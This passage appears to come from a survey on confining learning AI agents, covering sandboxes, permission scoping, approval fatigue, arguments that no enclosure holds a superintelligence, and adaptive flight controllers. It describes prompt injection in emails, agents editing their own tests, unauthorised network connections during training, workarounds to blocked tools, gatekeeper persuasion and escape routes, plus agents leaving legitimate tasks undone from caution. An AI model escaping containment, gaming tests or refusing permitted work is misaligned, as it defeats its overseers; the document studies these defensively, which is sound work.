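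The last layer is a log on another machine, where the agent can't edit it. The log lets people find out what happened, but it prevents nothing by itself. An alarm based on the log can stop the agent partway if somebody has decided what should trigger it.

### The guidelines of 2017

Babcock and colleagues were thinking about a future AI of roughly human ability or beyond, which might falsify its tests or copy itself to other computers. They didn't regard containment as a long-term solution. They wanted it so that researchers could safely test such a system while working on its goals. They divided the problem into seven parts:

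- **Threat model:** what the AI might want and be able to do.
- **Security against usability:** how much inconvenience researchers will put up with.
- **Mechanisms:** which tools to build the container from.
- **Sensitive information:** what the AI could use against its container, such as manuals for the software it runs on.
- **Human factors:** stress, manipulation, and employees who might release the AI on purpose.
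- **Tripwires:** monitors that shut the AI down at signs of trouble.
- **Graceful degradation:** staying secure after one part has failed.

Their treatment of usability has held up best. They distinguish three levels of containment by how much inconvenience researchers would tolerate. Light containment is convenient enough for people who don't think their project is dangerous, and includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment can add costs, such as extra real-time supervision, as long as they stay within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment should hold even against a superintelligence. It might restrict the AI to answering a few yes-or-no questions, and a company that used it would fall behind its competitors. By this classification, almost every agent sandbox in use today is light containment, although the models inside are far more capable than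 any in 2017.

They also feared that a secure but awkward container would lead a researcher to break something important just to get on with the work.

Babcock and colleagues considered VirtualBox and QEMU for virtual machines, and hoped that the machine-learning libraries Torch7 and Theano might support sandboxes within a programming language. Fast-starting virtual machines such as Firecracker have since greatly reduced the overhead of strong isolation. Their concern about graphics processors still applies. The drivers for these chips are complicated and need deep access to the hardware, and the system in *Steerability via constraints* still falls back on containers when an agent needs a graphics processor. Many agents don't need one, because the sandbox holds only the commands and files while the model runs elsewhere, whereas Babcock and colleagues had imagined the whole AI inside the sandbox.

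Their advice on sensitive information is harder to follow now. They thought hiding details of the container was feasible because researchers control everything the AI learns from, but developers now train language models on so much public text that it very likely includes those manuals. It is easier to control what a system keeps. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) suggested restarting the system from a saved copy so that nothing from one task carries over to the next. This returns to Lampson's condition that a confined program must be memoryless, but it also means the system learns nothing from the job.

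### Boundaries inside boundaries

Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security faults and found that every major sandboxing product they checked had a critical fault within the previous two years. They therefore recommended nesting several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a single fault can't defeat them all, and putting alarms in the outer ones.

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes nested sandboxes for an AI whose main goal is to be shut down and whose second goal is to help people. The designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI escape, and they put an off switch just outside it. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. An AI that is too capable should then switch itself off before it reaches the outside world.

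Conitzer has several doubts about this. Training may not produce exactly the goal the designers intended, and they may overlook a dangerous ability that doesn't open the inner sandbox. After a shutdown, people might simply strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on, until it no longer gives any warning. The last problem seems the most likely, since impatience alone could cause it.

*RAI Sandbox*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, runs a learned component, such as the part of a product that recognises objects, in a virtual machine without access to the rest of the system. Designers set the highest acceptable probability that the component will break a requirement, much as in Safe-visor, which CSIRO cites. The duplicate environment adds expense or slows the system, and some requirements are hard to express as a probability. The pattern is good for testing, but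 in a working product other components have to use the learned component's output, so somebody still has to decide how far to trust it.

### ROCK, a sandbox system for training

Training an agent takes many sandboxes at once. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the system behind ROME, an openly released coding agent. The system's sandbox manager, ROCK, can run tens of thousands of sandboxes simultaneously and has three main parts. *Admin* selects which sandboxes to start and allocates machines to them. *Workers* run the sandboxes, with one Worker on each machine. *Rocklet*, a small proxy, carries messages between the agent software and the sandboxes and enforces the rules on outbound traffic.

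A separate program, ROLL, does the training. If the task is to repair a bug, a round of training goes roughly like this:

1. Admin has a Worker start a sandbox from a stored image that contains the faulty code.
2. The model, running outside the sandbox, proposes a command. The sandbox executes it and returns the output.
3. This repeats until the attempt ends, which leaves a record of every command and result.
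4. A reward process turns the record into a score.
5. The scored record goes into a buffer. A training process takes a batch from the buffer, discards records that began under too old a version of the model, and computes new weights.
6. The system pauses the agents, copies the new weights to the processes that run the model, and continues.

The agent acts in one place while other processes calculate its score and change its weights. ROLL's designers separated these jobs mainly for speed, since each can then use as many machines as it needs. The separation also creates boundaries that a safety engineer would want, because an agent whose commands run only in its sandbox has no direct way to edit its own weights.

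A sandbox is less certain to protect the score. If the tests that produce the score are inside the sandbox, the agent may be able to change them, as the learners in *Countdown-Code* could. It is safer to keep the grading outside the sandbox, as Davidovich and colleagues did in their benchmark.

ROCK also contains failures well. Each task has its own sandbox, so an agent that crashes or wrecks its files doesn't disturb other tasks. Each sandbox also has its own network rules, although agents still made unauthorised outside connections during ROME's training.

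### A list of rights for one task

A sandbox limits where an agent can act, but many useful jobs involve real accounts outside it. For these, engineers can limit the individual actions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The list asks for a summary of recent emails and wants it posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. By the time the agent starts reading those emails, it has four rights:

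- search for emails from one particular sender with one particular subject line
- read the 20 most recent emails
- look up the user's Slack account
- send Slack messages to that account.

Any other action fails, including sending an email. If one of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but the command will fail.

The agent started with only one of the four rights, the search, because nobody knew yet what was on the to-do list. As the agent learns more, a language model proposes changes to its rights, and a conventional program checks whether the new rights permit anything the old ones didn't. A change that only removes rights takes effect immediately, but one that adds any needs approval, as 6% of the changes did in the tests.

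Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks with planted instructions. They first approved every addition to the agent's rights automatically, to imitate a careless user. The share of successful attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rights.

The agent in that experiment ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models are harder to fool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and no attack succeeded against either of them even without a defence. A strict list of permitted actions couldn't improve on that, and it reduced completed work from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to someone new. The test used one kind of attack and 20 trials per condition, so it doesn't show that the limits are useless. A learner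 in the middle of training may also lack the restraint of a finished model. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of a permission list depends on how badly the agent would behave without one.

### Safety gained and work lost

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, evaluated a small language model that reads a task's description and predicts which permissions to grant. The study uses 600 tasks from the six departments of an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The most dangerous permissions count 3 points each, the middle group 2 and the least dangerous 1, so an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

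Limiting agents to what their department might need removed 27.9% of the points, and adding limits for each task raised the share removed to 84.4%. An agent therefore keeps about 22 of the 31 points under the department limits alone and about 5 under both.

In exchange, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so they would fail unless the user granted it by hand. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should wrongly withhold permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be correct. No setting met both conditions. A larger general model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly withheld permissions from only 11% of tasks but granted more unneeded ones.

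The 84.4% figure is slightly inflated because it counts needed permissions that the system took away. It also measures what an agent could misuse, not harm prevented. Still, the gap between the two kinds of limit is so large that limits by job title look like a poor substitute for limits by task.

Davidovich and colleagues measured only the cost, but with stronger models and real programming work. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with full control of the computer and then with restricted network access, read-only system files and no administrator rights. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the loss depended heavily on whether the benchmark's standard solution still worked:

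| Tasks | Success without limits | Success under the strictest limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 82 that remained possible | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| 50 where the standard solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% |

Across all 89 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code.

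That persistence is useful in a finished agent but deserves more caution in a learner, because training would reinforce whichever workaround succeeded. If the limits had a gap, training might reinforce a workaround that exploited it.

An agent's own caution can also keep it from finishing legitimate work. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether office agents respect permissions, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.991 out of 1 for safety but left about 16% and 12% of legitimate tasks undone. These losses aren't directly comparable to those caused by external limits, but an agent without such limits would not necessarily complete every task.

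Better lists of permissions would reduce the loss. Leaving them to the model isn't enough, because research reviewed in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) found that models asked to predict permissions tend to omit some that the task needs and include some that it doesn't. *Aletheia* (2026) finds unnecessary permissions by experiment. It runs a coding task with all the permissions, then again with each one removed in turn, and checks whether the result still passes its tests. With 20 permissions, this takes 21 runs. But if the agent can download a library from either of two sites, removing access to one won't make the tests fail, so both permissions will look unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them.

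### Permissions for an agent that changes

A list of permissions suits the agent its writer had in mind, but a learner may become a rather different agent while the list stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent with permission to investigate a failing test. The agent later saves some untrusted output as a rule for itself and replaces a local test with one that uses the network. The changed agent keeps the access that the user granted to the original.

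In their scheme, the user fixes a ceiling B, the largest set of effects the agent may ever have under this grant. The agent's current rights are whatever it proposes, cut down to fit:

P = P(proposed) ∩ B.

For the agent repairing the tank's software, B might include reading the code, editing it, running the tests and sending the result to a reviewer. The agent could start with the first three rights and gain the fourth when an independent test passes. It could never gain the right to install software at the plant, however well it performed, because B doesn't include that right. Rights can shrink at any time without permission.

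A fixed ceiling on access improves on the licence for untrained users, which gives more access to anyone who has performed well. An agent often produces the evidence of its own performance, by running the tests or keeping the records. If that evidence is false, the ceiling still limits the agent to access the user had already accepted.

The user also lists the kinds of change that leave the permission in force, which might include a corrected note but not a new tool. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's rights are still below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under these rules, no change in the agent can produce effects beyond what the user granted. The proof assumes that every relevant action passes through a monitor the agent can't alter, and that the monitor never underestimates what an action will do. The second assumption is hard to meet when the agent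 can use a command line.

This scheme is hard to apply to an agent that keeps learning while in use. If the agent's weights change every hour, either its permission lapses every hour or the user has to accept weight changes in general. In the second case, safety depends almost entirely on the ceiling, so the ceiling should be low.

### When people click "yes"

All of these limits depend on people setting them and leaving them in place, and many people don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules allow almost anything.

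Most of the 97% were probably harmless requests, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more worrying. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people tire of approving requests.

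This objection is strong against asking permission for every action but weaker against confinement, which can make most requests unnecessary. Anthropic found that a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent could act freely inside it. Someone who used to get 100 requests a day would get 16, few enough that they might read each one. But even the testers who had seen few requests approved about five in six dangerous commands, so reducing the number of requests isn't enough.

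Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. The automatic check avoids that work by having a model judge each action. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but it is still a learned component and it let the rest through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

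Limits work best against impatience when a user can't remove them with a click. A tired programmer can approve an agent's request to delete the company's database, but the deletion will fail if the agent's credentials only allow reading. Somebody other than the programmer has to issue those credentials, and that person will also come under pressure to grant more access if a fifth of the tasks keep failing because the agent lacks permission.

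## The view that no enclosure will hold a capable enough learner

Sandboxes and short permission lists work fairly well against an agent that makes mistakes or follows a stranger's instructions. Some writers on AI expect them to fail against a system that plans much better than people do. They mostly mean *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book of that name as an intellect smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

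Bostrom sees confinement as a supplement to *alignment*, which means giving an AI goals that match what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think developers won't confine their systems and that confinement wouldn't work if they did. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who helped write the 2017 containment guidelines, doubts that anyone can fully control such a system by any method.

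Most of the arguments for this view apply to any very capable system, including one that doesn't learn. Learning makes the problem worse because it can make a system more capable after people have judged the enclosure strong enough.

### Useful output is a channel

It is easy to build an enclosure that holds anything. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. This AI would be safe but useless, because its owners want cures and new technology, which have to get out somehow.

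Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who builds what it designs. If the design is beyond any human, Alice will carry out steps she doesn't fully understand. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, the AI then has arms and legs, and we just call them "Alice". Alice has the AI so that she can follow its advice, so it doesn't need to talk her into anything improper.

Alice could test the design first, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to checking a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick her. Some harmful designs would pass even a properly run test. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) borrows an example from the writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI solves ecological problems by changing the composition of toothpaste so that human fertility falls over the long term. A month of ordinary product tests would find nothing wrong with the toothpaste.

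The argument is strong for inventions like that, but checking is sometimes much easier than inventing. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a conventional program can check every line, however clever the AI is. If it designs a new rule for the water tank's inlet, the guard still closes the valve at 8.75 m. So the choice between useless and dangerous is less stark than Yudkowsky and Soares make it. But most of what developers hope to get from a superintelligence is harder to check. Turchin thinks a very effectively isolated AI could do little except abstract mathematics.

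A narrower output gives the AI less influence. The usual proposal is an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found that even this presents considerable challenges. In the extreme version, the oracle may answer only yes or no. Each answer carries very little information, but 20 answers are enough to pick one design out of about a million. A team that builds a machine by asking thousands of these questions lets the oracle choose much of the design.

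### People can be persuaded

In all these schemes, people stand between the AI and the world, and people can be tricked. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom says he is sure that some employee somewhere is giving her account details to a caller who claims to be from the IT department. Disconnecting a computer from the network doesn't remove this weakness. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' summary of Bostrom's book, he thought that limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers might make it harder for the AI to trick its gatekeepers, but that any contact with a person compromises the isolation.

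Yudkowsky once played the AI in a private chat, with another person as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper would lose $20 by letting him out, while Yudkowsky risked nothing. The gatekeeper let him out and paid. One game with $20 at stake is weak evidence of how often trained staff would give in when the danger was real, but it does show that a person can lose this game to an opponent of merely human ability.

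Turchin would never give one person the authority to release the AI. A group would have to agree, after delays that give its members time to think, and each operator would have a supervisor. He compares this to flying. By his account, pilots make several mistakes an hour, but a second pilot and other protections keep accidents to about one in a million flights. A group is likely to offer less protection than a second pilot does, because an argument that convinces one member may well convince the others, while two pilots seldom make the same mistake at once.

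### Finding every flaw

Enclosures have faults because people build them. The defenders have to find every fault, because the system inside needs only one to escape. If there are 100 faults and the defenders have a 99% chance of finding each, they have a 37% chance of finding them all. Bostrom says we should probably not be very confident that an AI wouldn't find a bug, given that human hackers find them all the time.

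The record of ordinary software supports him. Babcock and colleagues found critical faults in every major sandboxing product, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 study that found 20 security faults in 11 software frameworks built around language models. Human researchers found those 20 faults, so the study doesn't show that a model would have discovered them.

Alarms partly reverse the asymmetry, because if one wrong move sets off an alarm, the confined system has to avoid every mistake. Defenders can also put one layer of containment inside another, and use AI to look for faults before they put anything dangerous inside. These measures help most when the defenders and the system are about equally able. IEET's summary of Bostrom notes that an alarm could fail against a much more able system in a way nobody anticipated.

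The defenders also cannot simply test the enclosure with the system it is meant to hold. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warn in *The AGI Containment Problem* that testing an AI of human-level or greater intelligence may be unsafe, since the AI might influence the people who run the tests.

### Pressure to loosen the limits

Yudkowsky and Soares say that fifteen years ago, sceptics claimed nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom. Companies now connect their models to people's email, photos and calendars, because a model with more access makes more money. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if one company kept its AI tightly confined, an AI from a more reckless company would gain control of the future.

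Turchin adds that a full containment system might take hundreds or even thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars, and that it could be obsolete as soon as a new kind of AI appeared. He also worries that owners who trusted such a system would run more dangerous experiments inside it.

This part of the case needs no assumptions about superintelligence, and the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks off is already evidence for it. But it is a prediction about how developers will behave, so it doesn't show whether an enclosure could hold a capable learner. A law requiring confinement would weaken the argument.

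Such a law would have to apply to everyone. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says that an unconfined AI may overtake a confined one as soon as somebody else is less careful. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a confined AI might be almost as useful as a free one, or could help people reach a more stable situation. In the discussion of the notes, a political scientist complains about how often people write "we". Rival states, and rival agencies within one state, will take different amounts of care.

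The same notes quote a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Bostrom answers that shutting a system down may not be easy once people depend on it, and he asks where the off switch to the internet is.

### What they would do instead

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to escape sooner or later, so he wants it to share human values and remain safe when it escapes. He is fairly optimistic that researchers can achieve this, but still sees a role for confinement during development. According to IEET's summary, he thinks alarms that shut a project down could be useful alongside other methods, although impatient developers might undermine them. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that alignment could work in principle, but see little hope of getting good results from an unaligned AI by keeping it in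 a box.

Yampolskiy has become more pessimistic. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposed a more secure confinement protocol that might delay harm from the AI while people benefited from it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. Yampolskiy now regards limits on a superintelligence's abilities as temporary at best, and notes that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable even in principle. He thinks AI can be made safer but never completely safe, which he considers inadequate when the risk is human extinction.

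His analysis concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He expects progress to force people to face this case eventually, and a method that worked there would also work in easier cases. He leaves those easier cases for later work, and some methods that fail in the worst case might still work in them. He accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

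Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules something out, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that", which is how Yudkowsky says he has always used the word. The arguments about Alice, gatekeepers and missed faults are of the second kind.

### The computability argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) offer a proof that starts from the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

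The rest of the proof turns a perfect harm detector into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always determines correctly whether program R, given input D, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only computes, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T finishes, and not otherwise.
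5. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes, for every possible T and I.
6. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, takes in data as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one harmful action available. They define containment as stopping the system when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. Containment therefore requires checking whether a program will cause harm, which no single algorithm can do in every case.

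The proof is sound, but the title of the Max Planck Society's press release about it, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, overstates the result. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but people may still be able to show that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

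The theorem also has little bearing on whether a particular enclosure will hold. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and opens the tank's inlet fully if it finds one. Nobody may know whether it will ever find one. But if the computer has no connection to the inlet, the program can't flood the floor, whether or not a counterexample exists. Engineers can prove this from the wiring without predicting what the program will do. The theorem assumes that the system has a harmful action available, and an enclosure is meant to remove such actions.

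A checker can also prevent harm by blocking everything it can't show to be safe, much as Sha's guard blocks any command from which the backup controller might not recover. Such a checker will block some harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem excludes only a checker that never errs in either direction. However, it might block nearly everything a superintelligence proposed, which would leave the superintelligence with little practical use.

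Alfonseca and colleagues foresee part of this reply. They note that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling, while people want superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. To show how hard even tiny programs are to analyze, they use the *busy beaver* problem, which is to find how much a very simple machine can write before it stops. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five internal states were still unsolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people can settle individual programs that no general method covers, but even these small ones took decades.

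CSER also suggests building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This looks harder now than in 2021, since an agent with a command line runs whatever code it writes. CSER concedes that complicated programs can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice, even if prediction is possible in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They accept that a checker with a small error rate may be possible, and point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They write that computability theory can't settle whether the same practical confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. The theorem therefore adds rather little to the case against confinement, which still depends on the less formal arguments.

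### Confinement for weaker systems

Supporters of confinement can accept nearly all of this and still want enclosures for systems below some level of ability. Stuart Armstrong concedes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that oracles are not particularly safe, but argues that they are strictly safer than unconfined general AI and that people can add many further precautions.

Turchin collects more than 50 such precautions and arranges them in four levels, modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant:

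| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Safe design | A reactor whose physics limits the chain reaction | Goals and structure that make failures mild |
| 2. Early detection | Emergency rods that stop the reaction | Limits on self-improvement, and monitors that stop the AI if it turns against its owners |
| 3. Barriers | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from the outside world |
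| 4. Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that is already loose |

The enclosure itself is only the third level. Turchin writes that if people actually need it, they have most likely already failed, and that it may offer something like a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. The inner levels matter more because they are meant to keep the AI from becoming too capable for the enclosure, just as a nuclear plant's operators keep the chain reaction steady. Blocking all improvement would make machine learning impossible, so he would allow ordinary learning but forbid larger changes, such as the AI rewriting its own code.

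Turchin guesses that an AI equal to about ten people working together could be useful and safe with these measures, and that one equal to more than 1,000 would break most of them. He calls the first figure an intuitive bet. It is also hard to apply to a system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Turchin recognises that danger depends on a combination of particular skills, general knowledge and problem-solving ability, and on what the system controls. For example, a self-driving car's autopilot is not very intelligent, but it is dangerous because it controls a heavy car.

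### A thousand uses

Turchin also argues that people may not need perfect safety. A self-driving car makes billions of decisions, but an oracle that worked on a few very hard problems might answer only 1,000 questions. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through all of them without one is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. After 10,000 uses the chance is 37%, and after 100,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. The tank network, at one command a second, would get through 1,000 uses in 17 minutes. Turchin's advice is to use the powerful system as rarely as possible, for instance by asking it once for the code of a narrow program that searches for new drugs. People would then run the narrow program as often as they liked, much as a plant runs a fixed model after the learning is over.

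The formula treats the uses as independent, each with the same risk whatever happened before. Under some kinds of dependence, further uses add no risk. If the 1 in 10,000 were the chance that the system was hostile from the start and would attack at once, the first use would reveal whether it was hostile, and 1,000 uses would be no riskier than one.

Over 1,000 uses, a constant 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster per use leaves a 90% chance of avoiding one, but if the risk climbs steadily to 1 in 1,000 by the last use, that chance falls to 58%. The risk from a learner is likely to grow because it gets more capable and remembers what it has seen of the enclosure. Restarting it from a saved copy before each question, as Drexler suggested, removes both causes, but it doesn't stop the operators from becoming careless after 900 uneventful sessions or asking for more ambitious designs.

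It is also unclear how anyone would know the risk was 1 in 10,000. By the same arithmetic as for operating hours, engineers would need about 30,000 uses without a disaster, 30 times the planned number, to be 95% confident that the risk was no higher. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000 and the tests were as dangerous as real use, the tests would have a 95% chance of causing a disaster.

The alternative is to calculate the risk from the layers. Turchin notes that four layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in 10,000, if their failures are independent. Suppose that once in 1,000 uses something defeats all four at once, such as an administrator who has been persuaded to help. The total risk per use is about 1 in 900, and the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without all four layers failing is 33%.

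Turchin makes a similar calculation for about 30 weak measures, each with a 90% chance of failing. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the measures fall into five groups whose members fail together, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%.

Turchin reports that Yudkowsky objects to multiplying probabilities in this way, and suggests this is because an agent's chance of passing each stage depends on how capable it is, so one that is capable enough will pass them all. The designers of a nuclear plant can worry mainly about shared causes of failure, such as a flood or a power cut, because neutrons don't look for a way out of the reactor. With an AI, the shared cause may be its own ability. Multiplication is a reasonable approximation for a weak system that mostly runs into barriers by accident, but it becomes less reliable as the system gets better at planning. Turchin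 limits his claim to AI of roughly human level that people use a limited number of times. He expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AIs run for many years.

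## The view that a learner must practise on the real system

Using a powerful system as rarely as possible makes sense if people lose little by keeping it away from the work. Some researchers think people lose a lot, including some safety. A learner that never touches the real water tank can't discover that the inlet valve sticks in cold weather, and neither can engineers who test the learner only in a simulator.

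### Raising a harmless learner

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can handle environments its designers didn't foresee. Such a system has to adapt, so its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its code. Even someone with the full source code couldn't predict what it would do after a long time in a complicated world. They conclude that nobody can prove it safe in advance, and that proposals about its safety are weak conjecture until there are running systems to study.

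Bieger and colleagues would raise the system like a child. It would start with almost no knowledge and only the computing power its developers gave it. The developers would choose what it learned, teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals, and watch for warning signs, such as attempts to acquire resources. Even in the most dramatic forecasts, an AI doesn't go from harmless to dangerous in a single step, so there would be time to intervene. Bieger and colleagues also accept confinement and monitoring at this early stage, since a baby-level system couldn't persuade anyone to release it. They want the early work done in a laboratory, and would let the system develop only as far as people were comfortable with.

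Their claim about proofs is too broad for machines with a good mathematical model. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee holds even when nobody can predict the learner's choices, as long as the guard's model of the machine is right. The claim is more convincing for a system that works in the open world, where nobody has such a model.

The premise that a learner starts out harmless is less plausible now than it once was. Bieger and colleagues wrote that a system could acquire vast knowledge once it had both learned to read and gained internet access. Developers now train a language model on an enormous amount of text before it practises on its first real task, and by then it has picked up skills that nobody chose to teach it. Training can also go wrong unintentionally, as it did with Jose and Stastny's model, which learned to cheat at programming and then treated colleagues worse.

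A learner that starts out knowledgeable can still have very little authority at first. It is then harmless because its access is limited, and somebody has to maintain those limits.

### The X-15

Aircraft engineers have let controllers adjust themselves in flight since the late 1950s. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew from fairly thick air to the edge of space, where tail surfaces have almost no effect. A controller's *gain* is how far it moves those surfaces to correct a given error. A gain that suits thin air is far too high in the thicker air at lower altitudes.

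One of the three X-15s had a system that set its own gains for pitch, roll and yaw. It raised each gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, then tried to hold it there. This learner changed only three numbers, but it adjusted its own behaviour from feedback while a pilot's life depended on it.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers the system's 65 flights, which began in December 1961. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s. It did better in thin air, particularly on re-entry, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere. Using a fixed controller therefore sacrificed little performance except where conditions changed fastest.

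The weakness was in the feedback. Electrical noise or a sharp movement of the stick could look like trembling, so the system reduced its gain when the pilot needed it. Very large commands could hide the trembling, and the gain then rose above the safe level. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, lost his heading and went into a spin. After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they would go. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

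Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to the motor, which nobody had tested for high altitude. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear malfunctions. But the oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and it was known that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented them by switching the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required, but he apparently forgot under an extremely high workload. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

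Supporters of practice on the real system can cite Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, who says in a NASA article (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation today might not find this oscillation. But Orr recommends finding it with classical mathematical analysis, which requires no flying.

NASA later designed an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System, a rocket that nobody could fly for practice. The designers kept a fixed controller and let the adaptive part modify it. In 2013, they tested the software on more than 100 trajectories in an F/A-18 jet programmed to move like the rocket. The tests exposed the software to real air, sensors and delays in an aircraft that could land afterwards.

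### A network that learned on an F-15

According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between stability and performance led researchers to self-adjusting controllers with provable stability. From early 2006, NASA flew one of these controllers, a neural network that learned in flight to compensate for damage, on a modified F-15.

Engineers locked one of the two tail surfaces to imitate damage. Pulling the stick then produced half the usual pitch and rolled the aircraft. The network ran on its own computer and kept updating its corrections. The main flight computers limited the size of these corrections and could disconnect the network.

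The pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated how hard it was, with lower numbers for easier flying. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues, 2009) reports an average rating of 4 with the locked surface and no learning, and 5 with the network on. One pilot's rating went from 4 to 7 because the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as he corrected it.

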